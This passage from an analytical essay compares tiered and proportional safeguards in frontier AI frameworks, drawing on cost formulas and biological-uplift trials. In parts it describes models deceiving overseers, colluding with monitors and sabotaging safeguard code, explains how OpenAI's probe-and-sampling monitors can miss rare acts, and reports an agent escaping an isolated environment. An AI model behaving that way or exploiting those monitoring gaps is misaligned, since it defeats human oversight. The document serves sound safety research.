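For weapons and cyberattacks, a model at the upper level often has a different kind of capability, not just more of the capability that defines the lower level, although the names of these levels suggest otherwise.

OpenAI has two biological thresholds. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new threat or completes the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human intervention. Successive models could make novices far more likely to produce a known pathogen and still all stay at High, as long as none of them helped experts make anything new or could complete the whole process alone.

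Conversely, a specialised tool could help experts design new pathogens while being almost useless to a novice, as the genomic language models described earlier suggest. It might meet OpenAI's definition of Critical without meeting its definition of High. OpenAI's levels make sense as a ranking of how bad the outcome could be, but a model does not have to reach them in that order.

A similar change occurs in cybersecurity. At the High level, the model removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's main concern at this level is that criminals could run far more attacks of kinds defenders already know. At the Critical level, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws, as Astra can, or carry out new strategies from start to finish when given only a goal. Attacks would then be harder to predict as well as more numerous.

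Anthropic separates its two weapons thresholds by the attacker's background. The lower one concerns people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree. The upper one concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could help it finish the weapon. To reach the upper threshold, a model must be able to substitute for that specialist, and the resulting weapon must have the potential to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

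Anthropic has changed the definition of this upper threshold, rather than simply raising or lowering it. In 2025, Anthropic defined it by the help a model could give to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. The 2026 definition focuses on the expertise a team lacks and does not require the team to belong to a state. Anthropic said a May 2026 revision was meant to track the threat more closely.

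Google's tracked and critical biological levels both involve attackers with low to medium resources, but differ in the size of the harm. A model might reach the tracked level if it could help these attackers carry out an attack with significant casualties, while the critical level requires a contribution to harm on a severe scale.

These differences justify tiers for a reason other than saving money. If a model starts to help a new kind of attacker, the developer may need different safeguards, not just stronger ones. A classifier that reliably blocks a student's questions about known pathogens could miss an expert's questions about altering an obscure one. This may be why Anthropic's own plan for the upper threshold extends protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry go further and would probably require security around RAND's level 4.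 A policy based only on how far a model exceeds the first threshold could keep strengthening the wrong safeguard.

The choice of security level also depends on more than capability. Google recommends security level 2+ for models at its critical cyber level, even though it thinks well-resourced states might want to steal them. It reasons that defenders could adapt to a theft, partly by automating their own work, and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. Defences against biological weapons are harder to build, but Google recommends 2+ there too, because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be highly skilled thieves.

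AI research comes closest to a single scale, since OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds both concern how much faster the company can improve its models. A model is High if its effect is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test for Critical is that the company can make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keep this up for several months.

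Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be expressed in numbers. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, with the automation of research plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's illustration, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, so effective scale grows 9-fold. At double the speed, they would make two years' progress in one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). If progress is *r* times as fast as normal, the yearly growth is 9^*r*.

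A developer could use a formula like this to work out how far its model was from the threshold. At *r* = 1.9, growth would be about 65-fold and this condition would not be met. At *r* = 3, growth would be 729-fold, and the model would be in the same tier as one at *r* = 2.

### Differences inside a level

The main weakness of tiers is that a developer can't tell from a model's level how far it exceeds the threshold. Suppose a novice working without AI has a 1% chance of making a known pathogen. One model raises the chance to 5%, and another to 30%. If 100 novices tried with each model, the first would add about 4 successes and the second about 29. OpenAI would rate both models High if it judged that both gave meaningful help and neither was Critical.

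The top tier is the widest because it has no upper limit. Google calls its critical cyber threshold "Cyber uplift level 1", but its current framework has no level 2 for cyber, weapons or manipulation. If a model passes one of these thresholds and its successor is far more dangerous in the same area, the successor will not cross another misuse threshold. OpenAI has no level above Critical either, so once it has specified safeguards good enough to end the halt, no further threshold requires stronger ones.

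The frameworks do let companies respond to differences between models at the same level. Google's assessors can consider the likelihood and consequences of misuse, and they could reasonably ask for stronger safeguards on the model that gives novices a 30% chance. But Google does not list how far a model exceeds the threshold as a separate factor, and some of the factors it does list can weaken a model's safeguards even if its capability stays the same. For example, Google can accept less security than it recommends if that matches the security of similar models elsewhere.

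Google can also reopen its assessment when a new version of a model has meaningful new capabilities that might undermine the case for accepting its risks. Similarly, when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, even if the new model crosses no further threshold. It also publishes a broader report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards. These rules make it more likely that someone will notice a large increase in danger within a tier, but they don't determine what the developer must do about it.

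Developers could also add tiers. Anthropic says it may be sensible to have earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Each added tier reduces how much models with the same safeguards can differ. If two equal tiers divide a range of 100 points, models up to 50 points apart can get the same safeguards, and with five tiers the largest gap falls to 20 points.

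Test error limits how many levels a developer can use. If a test score can be off by 15 points in either direction, a level has to be more than 30 points wide for the developer to be sure of correctly placing even a model in the middle of it. A range of 100 points then has room for three useful levels. With five, the developer couldn't be sure of any model's level, except perhaps at the two ends of the range. Having only a few levels may therefore be a sensible response to poor measurement, as well as a way to keep the rules simple.

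Tiers also affect what developers try to find out. Once OpenAI has placed a model at High, the only remaining question about its level is whether it is Critical. If a rule-out evaluation shows that it isn't, the company can stop testing without learning whether the model raises a novice's chance of success to 5% or to 30%.

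## The case for safeguards that grow with the risk

Two models in the same tier can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, like the two that helped novices make a known pathogen. If every pathogen did the same damage, the stronger model would be about seven times as dangerous as the weaker one, and blocking the same share of its misuse would prevent about seven times as much harm. A safeguard whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits for the weaker model could therefore be worthwhile for the stronger one.

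The difference could be even larger, because more people may attempt an attack that is likely to work. But more capability does not always bring much more harm. If a model already gives novices a 90% chance of success, a successor that gives them a 99% chance increases the number of pathogens they make by only a tenth. After that, harm grows only if more people attack or if the model helps them make a more harmful pathogen. The argument for scaled safeguards therefore depends on harm continuing to rise as capability goes well beyond the threshold.

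### How much protection is worth buying

A simple formula shows how the right amount of protection depends on the harm. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. Let *H* be the expected harm from a model without safeguards. Safeguards of strength *s* let through a fraction *e*^(−*s*) of that harm, so one unit of strength lets through about 37% and two units about 14%. Each unit costs *k*. The total loss is the cost of the safeguards plus the harm that gets past them:

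*L* = *ks* + *He*^(−*s*).

A little more strength is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. The developer should stop when the two are equal, which happens when *k* = *He*^(−*s*), or

*s* = ln(*H*/*k*).

If *H* is below *k*, the best safeguard strength is zero, because even a little protection costs more than the harm it prevents. The formula therefore produces a threshold at *H* = *k* without an explicit rule setting one.

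The table shows the results if *k* is $10 million.

| Harm without safeguards | Best strength | Cost of safeguards | Remaining harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | 2.3 | $23 million | $10 million | $33 million |
| $1 billion | 4.6 | $46 million | $10 million | $56 million |
| $10 billion | 6.9 | $69 million | $10 million | $79 million |

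Each tenfold rise in harm requires about 2.3 more units of safeguard strength, because ln 10 is about 2.3. A developer following the formula would therefore vary the safeguards so that the remaining harm stays at *k* for every model above the threshold.

How steeply protection should rise with capability depends on how quickly harm rises. Suppose that *H* equals *k* at a capability of 100 and grows tenfold with every further 20 points. The model at 102 then needs only 0.23 units of strength, and the model at 180 needs 9.2. If harm instead grew in proportion to the excess over the threshold, the required strength would rise more and more slowly, with each doubling of the excess adding only 0.7 units.

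Under the formula, using weak safeguards for every model is worse than using strong ones for every model. If a developer used safeguards of strength 2.3 throughout, about $1 billion of harm would remain from the model in the last row. If it used strength 6.9 throughout, it would lose only about $36 million more than necessary on the $100 million model. One strong set of safeguards may therefore be reasonable for a company with few models, but a company with fifty models in the $100 million row would waste about $1.8 billion by using it.

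The formula also includes all the harm, whoever suffers it. The developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the harm from a weapon or a large cyberattack would fall on other people. If a company expected to bear 1% of the harm, it would treat a $1 billion danger as a $10 million one and, by the same formula, buy no protection.

### Safeguards that come in blocks

Developers usually can't buy safeguards in arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose protection comes in blocks that each cost $23 million and cut the remaining harm by 90%. The first block prevents 90% of the harm, so it is worth buying once *H* passes about $26 million. The second prevents 90% of what is left, so it is worth buying above about $260 million, and the third above about $2.6 billion.

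Safeguards now increase in steps instead of continuously, with each step at ten times the harm of the one before. This adds little to the total loss, which is never more than about $6 million above what it would be with perfectly adjustable safeguards. Larger blocks cost more, because a developer must choose between far too little protection and far too much over a wider range.

A set-up cost has a similar effect at the bottom of the ramp. If a developer had to spend $20 million before it could apply any safeguards, it should wait until *H* reached about $45 million and then begin at a strength of 1.5. This is one reason for a scaled policy to start with basic safeguards at the threshold instead of none.

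Engineers in other industries have used such a staircase for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for automatic protection, such as a system that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too far. For systems that seldom have to act, the levels are:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
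|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

To choose a level, engineers estimate the risk without the system and compare it with the risk they will tolerate. If a vessel would burst once in 10 years without a shutdown system, and they will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years, the system must cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, which requires SIL 3. If even SIL 4 would be too weak, they have to add another kind of protection, such as a pressure relief valve.

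Each SIL corresponds to about 2.3 units of strength in the formula above. The levels therefore show that stepped safeguards can closely match the size of a risk, if someone can estimate both the risk and how often the safeguard fails.

AI safeguards are harder to assess than pressure sensors, which have a measurable failure rate, and they also have to withstand people who look for ways around them. Even in industry, engineers find it hard to estimate the safety integrity level (SIL) of complex software, and they sometimes call a system SIL 3 merely because they followed the development process for SIL 3. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it called its protection ten times stronger because it had added a second classifier.

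### Safeguards that fail together

The formula assumes that each added safeguard stops the same share of whatever got past the others. If two classifiers each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But if the developer trained both on similar data, a jailbreak that gets past one will often get past the other. If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 5%.

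In the worst case, some attacks get past every safeguard of a given kind. If a share *f* of the harm can't be stopped by any amount of such protection, the remaining harm is *k* + *fH* instead of *k*, so it grows with the danger of the model. With *f* at 1% and *H* at $10 billion, about $110 million of harm remains, and $100 million of that would remain however much the developer spent. To reduce that $100 million, the developer needs a different kind of safeguard or has to limit who can use the model.

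Safety engineers answer this problem with defence in depth, which means layering several different kinds of safeguard. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend it for AI and quote the US nuclear regulator's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". OpenAI now combines sandboxing with monitoring because it concluded that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models. It has also tried to design its network so that one compromised workload is not enough to give a model internet access.

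Different kinds of safeguard layers are less likely to fail together, but they still can. A model that broke into the system storing a monitor's logs might defeat the sandbox and the monitor at once. Developers would need to know how often such joint failures happen before they could say that a model ten times as dangerous had safeguards ten times as strong.

### Models that weaken their own safeguards

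The formula also gives a safeguard the same effect on every model. OpenAI's framework describes several ways this could be wrong. A capable model might deceive its overseers, collude with the models that monitor it, or gradually plant weaknesses in the safeguards' code. If a model at the High or Critical level showed such abilities or tendencies, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards work despite them.

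Monitoring may become harder even if a model isn't trying to evade it. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises, and it wants the test for passing its first proposed capability limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, so they can catch a model that writes down its plan to cheat much more easily than one that leaves the plan out.

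Suppose that each unit of safeguards has half its usual effect on a more capable model. The share of the harm that gets through is then *e*^(−*s*/2) instead of *e*^(−*s*). For a danger of $1 billion, the best strength rises from 4.6 to 7.8 units, the cost from $46 million to $78 million, and the remaining harm from $10 million to $20 million. A developer that scaled its safeguards only with the size of the danger would therefore buy too little.

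This strengthens the case for scaling safeguards with the risk, up to a point. If the safeguards became almost useless, the formula would give a strength of zero, because no amount would reduce the risk enough to justify the burden. The sensible response would then be to withhold the model or stop training it, which is closer to a binary trigger.

More capable models can also improve safeguards. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and thinks this will let monitoring, alignment and security scale with capability. It already has teams of its strongest models try to escape their test environments so that it can find the weak points first. But a company would then be relying on models to guard against others of the same generation, which might share the same faults.

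Some evidence suggests that better safeguards can keep up with a new model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's private reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated ones. In the formula, that 270-fold reduction would equal 5.6 units of strength. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test covered only one kind of attack, so the safeguards might do much worse against untested methods.

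### Dials and switches

A policy can scale only the safeguards that developers can apply in degrees, and some safeguards are closer to being either on or off.

| Safeguard | How far a developer can vary it |
|---|---|
| Classifier sensitivity | Almost continuously, by lowering the score at which the classifier flags a request, though this also produces more false alarms |
| Share of activity monitored | Almost continuously, by covering more workloads or reviewing a larger random sample |
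| User vetting | In small steps, by asking for more proof of identity and purpose, or by admitting fewer organisations |
| Weight security | In a few large steps, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker |
| Releasing weights | Hardly at all, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded |
| Halting training | A switch for a single training run, but a dial for a whole company |

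OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, which it described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), shows how safeguards can be adjusted to the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers called activation probes first check for worrying patterns inside the model. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. A second model reviews what they flag, and if it also finds something suspicious, an investigative agent examines the case in detail. Most activity therefore gets only the first check, which takes little compute.

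OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. If the probes miss a kind of misbehaviour entirely, the chance that the sample includes at least one of *n* separate cases is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is about 51% for 14 cases and 95% for 59. With a 20% sample, the chance for 14 cases would be about 95%. OpenAI could raise the share to any figure for a more dangerous model. But sampling is a poor defence against a single catastrophic act, because a 5% sample would miss it 19 times out of 20.

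OpenAI skips the probes for its riskiest activity. NDTV Profit reports that the largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, go straight to the model-based reviewer, as does all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

A company can also adjust user vetting by changing how many users it admits. Each user either has access or doesn't, but the company can admit fifty organisations or fifty thousand. OpenAI's framework calls this safeguard "trust-based access" and lets OpenAI argue that the people who get a model will not use it to cause severe harm. Vetting doesn't protect against theft of the model, and it works only as well as the company judges its users.

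Halting training seems to be an all-or-nothing safeguard. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI has a control that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days after an agent reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run without it would have to stop, regardless of how dangerous the model was.

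But a company can slow down partially. In August 2026, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while those allotted to other classes rose by 17.2%. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while continuing smaller ones. Slowing down this way reduces work on the most dangerous model but may speed up work on others.

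### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference is the computing used to run a model, and agents use a great deal of it during training and testing as well as afterwards. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, so if a company used 1,000 chips for inference and monitored the work of 400 of them, monitoring would take the equivalent of 80 chips, or 8% of the total.

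The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the cost also varies a lot between workloads, and that a company spokesperson said it reflects internal research. We can therefore infer little from it about the cost of monitoring customers. It also leaves out staff time and delays. OpenAI says that isolating its research systems more strongly was very costly and delayed frontier research, but it gives no number.

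Still, such a figure lets a developer decide what to monitor. Suppose a workload uses $1 million of inference, so monitoring it costs $200,000, and the monitor would prevent 80% of any harm. Monitoring is worthwhile if the expected harm without it exceeds $250,000. For a weak model, only the riskiest workloads would pass that test, such as agents with access to outside networks. As models become more capable, more workloads would pass. The developer's overall coverage would then rise gradually, even though it would monitor each workload either fully or not at all.

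OpenAI has applied broader monitoring to its more capable models. In August 2026, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, it required monitoring of all inference with tools. By the end of October, according to The Tribune, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, and most workloads for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

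To do this, OpenAI only had to rank its models. It is much easier to judge that a new model is at least as capable as Astra than to measure how far either one exceeds a danger threshold. But a ranking doesn't show how much extra protection the stronger model needs. Monitoring coverage also has a limit, because once a company monitors everything, it can increase protection only by improving the monitors.

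### Proportion, and Google's case for stopping at one level

Developers broadly accept the principle behind scaled safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes reducing each risk according to its impact and how much the company can affect it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) explains that developers adjust their safeguards to the likely attackers, their own resources and how much residual risk they will accept.

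Proportionate safeguards do not always increase as capability rises. Google keeps security at level 2+ for every model past its critical cyber threshold, citing automated defence and the harm stronger security would do to innovation.

The argument about defence supports a lower level of security, but not necessarily the same level for every model. If automated defence prevented 90% of the harm from a stolen model, *H* would fall to a tenth and the best strength would fall by 2.3 units. This reduction would be the same at every level of capability, so a more dangerous model would still need more security than a less dangerous one. Security should stay constant only if defence improves as fast as attack.

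A more capable model might also help defenders, because it can find the same flaws for the owner of the software as for an attacker. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", but says the advantage may be temporary. It also lists old problems that slow defence, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Even if a model finds a flaw quickly, an organisation gains little if it takes months to install the fix.

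Harm to innovation works in a similar way. Doubling *k* lowers the best safeguard strength by 0.7 units for every model but leaves the slope unchanged. The stronger version of Google's argument is that security increases in large steps. If moving from level 2+ to level 3 would seriously slow research, staying at 2+ can be right over a wide range of capability.

If a model is dangerous enough, the next level of security should be worth its drawbacks. Google accepts this for fully automated AI research, where it recommends security level 4 even though this would substantially hinder innovation. It has not set a point at which more dangerous cyber models would call for stronger security, though it says its actual security may often exceed its recommendations.

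### When rivals have the same capability

OpenAI, like Google, also considers marginal risk, which is the harm a model would add beyond what people could already cause with other companies' models. How far a model exceeds the threshold seems to matter less if attackers could use another company's equally capable model instead.

Suppose two rival developers have equally capable models that could each cause $1 billion of harm without safeguards, and attackers use whichever is easier to misuse. The first developer's safeguards have a strength of 2.3, so they let through 10% of the harm, or $100 million. The second developer would gain nothing by going beyond 2.3, because attackers would use the first developer's model instead. Acting alone, the second developer should therefore stop at 2.3, although the formula gave 4.6 for a danger of this size.

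The rival could reason the same way, and both would stay at 2.3. If both moved to 4.6, they would together spend $46 million more and prevent $90 million of harm. But a company that moved alone would spend $23 million more and prevent none. OpenAI cites collective action problems as one reason for international standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

OpenAI's framework sets conditions meant to keep marginal-risk reasoning from becoming a race to the bottom. The company may lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the example, OpenAI could go down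 to just above 2.3. Google sets no such minimum when it considers rival models.

A rival's model is also irrelevant to some dangers. If a developer lost control of its model, an equally capable one elsewhere would not undo the damage. Google's list of factors for judging misuse risk includes what other public models offer, but its corresponding list for AI research and misalignment does not mention other models.

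The rival's capability may also depend on the developer's safeguards. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a model on another model's outputs without permission, and the copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the protections. A leading developer with weak safeguards could therefore help create the unprotected rival that it later cites as a reason to weaken its safeguards further.

Marginal-risk reasoning justifies a much smaller reduction in safeguards when a model is well ahead of its rivals. On the earlier scale, harm is $10 million at 100 and grows tenfold every 20 points, so a model at 180 could cause $100 billion of harm, while an unprotected rival at 150 could cause about $3 billion. Subtracting the rival's share would leave about $97 billion and lower the best safeguard strength by only 0.03 units. If the rival were also at 180 and unprotected, there would be almost no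 additional misuse to prevent. A developer that wants to rely on marginal risk therefore has to know how far its model exceeds both the threshold and its rivals.

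## Whether tests can show how far a model is over the line

Scaled safeguards don't require a precise estimate of the harm a model could do. In the earlier formula, the best safeguard strength depends on the logarithm of the harm, so a tenfold error shifts it by only about 2.3 units. But underestimating costs more than overestimating. If a model could cause $1 billion of harm, an estimate of $10 billion makes the total loss about $14 million higher than a correct estimate would, while an estimate of $100 million makes it about $67 million higher.

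Tests would therefore be good enough for choosing safeguards if they could estimate the danger to within about a factor of ten and seldom underestimated it. Tests of biological weapons risk don't yet meet this standard. Tests of cyberattack risk come closer, but they also have trouble with the most capable models.

### Why failing a test is more informative than passing it

Most biology tests are rule-out evaluations, which can lower a developer's estimate of the danger much more than they can raise it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could coach a novice through making a pathogen, and gives the model a written test. A model with this ability would pass 98% of the time, but a model without it would still pass 60% of the time, because knowing the textbooks is often enough. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls from 20% to about 1%, but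 if it passes, the chance rises only to 29%.

A harder test would help because fewer harmless models would pass it. If only 5% of them did, a model that passed would have an 83% chance of being dangerous.

In his 2024 essay, Luca Righetti described how developers keep running into this problem as they make their tests harder. At the time, models could answer difficult biology questions as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question and could look things up. Models were still much worse than researchers at working out why an experiment had failed, which was some reassurance. But he pointed out that if models learned to do this, a sceptic could still say that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask them. He worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test, while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards.

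Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and that models now outperform experts on most such benchmarks.

Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests by June 2025. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models scored close to the maximum on most of these benchmarks. Ho and Berg concluded that the test results made it plausible, but were not strong evidence, that models could enable amateurs to build a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

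Some of the other tests are hard for outsiders to interpret at all. For Opus 4, Anthropic set one warning level at a fivefold improvement over people who had only the internet, and those people scored 25%. Ho and Berg point out that this would put the warning level at 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic did not say whether they could.

Companies also use different private tests, so outsiders rarely learn how one company's model does on another's test. A developer that relies on marginal risk therefore has difficulty saying how far its model exceeds its rivals' models.

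A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a capability only if it has had enough attempts. If a model fails a task *n* times in a row, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below *p* when (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05. They need 59 straight failures to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi developed tests of this kind in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* When they applied the tests to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

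### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on uplift in a real laboratory comes from the mid-2025 trial mentioned earlier, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience with the main laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

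The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The researchers set the goals, but participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

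The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks.

On other measures, the AI group did somewhat better. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

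Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no uplift, so the interval includes the possibilities that AI lowered the chance of success, left it unchanged or more than doubled it. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

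Suppose 10 out of 100 novices would succeed at a task without AI. With AI, about 14 would succeed on the central estimate (4 more), 26 at the top of the interval (16 more) and 7 at the bottom (3 fewer). If harm were proportional to the added successes, safeguards would need to be only about 1.4 units stronger at the top of the interval than at the central estimate, but at the bottom none would be needed. So the trial limits how much protection these models could have needed, but it does not show whether they needed any.

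In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them, perhaps fivefold, and test whether the true effect is below it, rather than treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. By this standard, Hong and colleagues have fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift, but they can't rule out a doubling. If AI had made people five times as likely to complete the core tasks, about 25 people in the AI group would have done so instead of 4.

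An uplift ratio can be a poor guide to danger, however. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer it partly because it allows comparisons between tasks. But a model that raises success from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5 and adds 4 successes per 100 attempts, while one that raises it from 20% to 60% has a ratio of 3 and adds 40. If no one can do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite even if very few people succeed with it, though Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. A developer choosing safeguards needs to know both the ratio and how many successes the model adds.

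### How many people a trial needs

When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected much higher success rates, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group completing the core tasks. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the forecasts were 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

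A standard formula shows how many people a larger trial would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For 5% and 10%, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which lowers the number needed to about 340, still more than four times the size of each of their groups.

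| Success rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 |
| 5% and 20% | 70 |
| 5% and 30% | 30 |

The top row shows why trials are a poor way to make fine distinctions between models above the threshold. If unaided novices succeed 5% of the time, a model that raises this to 15% adds twice as many successes as one that raises it to 10%. But a developer would need a trial of about 1,360 people to tell the two models apart.

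Large differences are much easier to detect. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift that future trials might find. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a trial with about 70 people per group would probably detect an increase that large, and Hong and colleagues had slightly more people than that. Trials of feasible size could therefore distinguish a model that helps novices a little from one that helps them a lot. This might be enough to choose between two or three levels of safeguards, but not to adjust safeguards continuously.

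Sample size also accounts for only part of the uncertainty, because even a trial with thousands of participants would measure only how people did on the tasks they were given. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and had them do the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. Ho and Berg note that a trial may overestimate uplift if its task is too easy or if it supplies equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It may underestimate uplift because real attackers could be more determined and have more time.

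### Other users and newer models

AI helped novices much more with biology questions on a screen than with work in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the company Scale AI, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This interval is well above 1, unlike the one from the laboratory trial.

The models often did even better without the novices. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. If novices used only part of what the models can do, uplift could rise as people get better at using them, even without a new model.

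It's not clear why these high scores didn't lead to more success in the laboratory. One explanation is that practical skill is hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND have since analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that they often contained incorrect advice from the models.

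The difference matters for predicting how dangerous newer models are. A more knowledgeable model might add little uplift if poor manual skill was the main obstacle, but one that makes fewer mistakes could help a lot more if wrong advice was a large part of the problem. Hong and colleagues found, for instance, that models frequently gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. They note that more specialised biology tools have since reduced such errors, and caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

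Righetti says that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The results, which appeared in February 2026, were for models from the previous summer. The trial therefore gives at best a rough starting point for estimating how far a late-2026 model exceeds the threshold.

There is even less evidence about trained biologists. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may depend on how much users already know, and that experts might use AI to work in neighbouring fields. Experts can also recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. The review cites an early OpenAI study in which 100 people used either GPT-4 or only the internet to answer questions about creating biological threats. AI improved accuracy slightly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant. The people with doctorates gained more than the students,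 but the groups were so small that this could easily be chance.

Newer models seem to help experts more, at least in written exercises. In one that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% without it. But none of the plans was fully workable.

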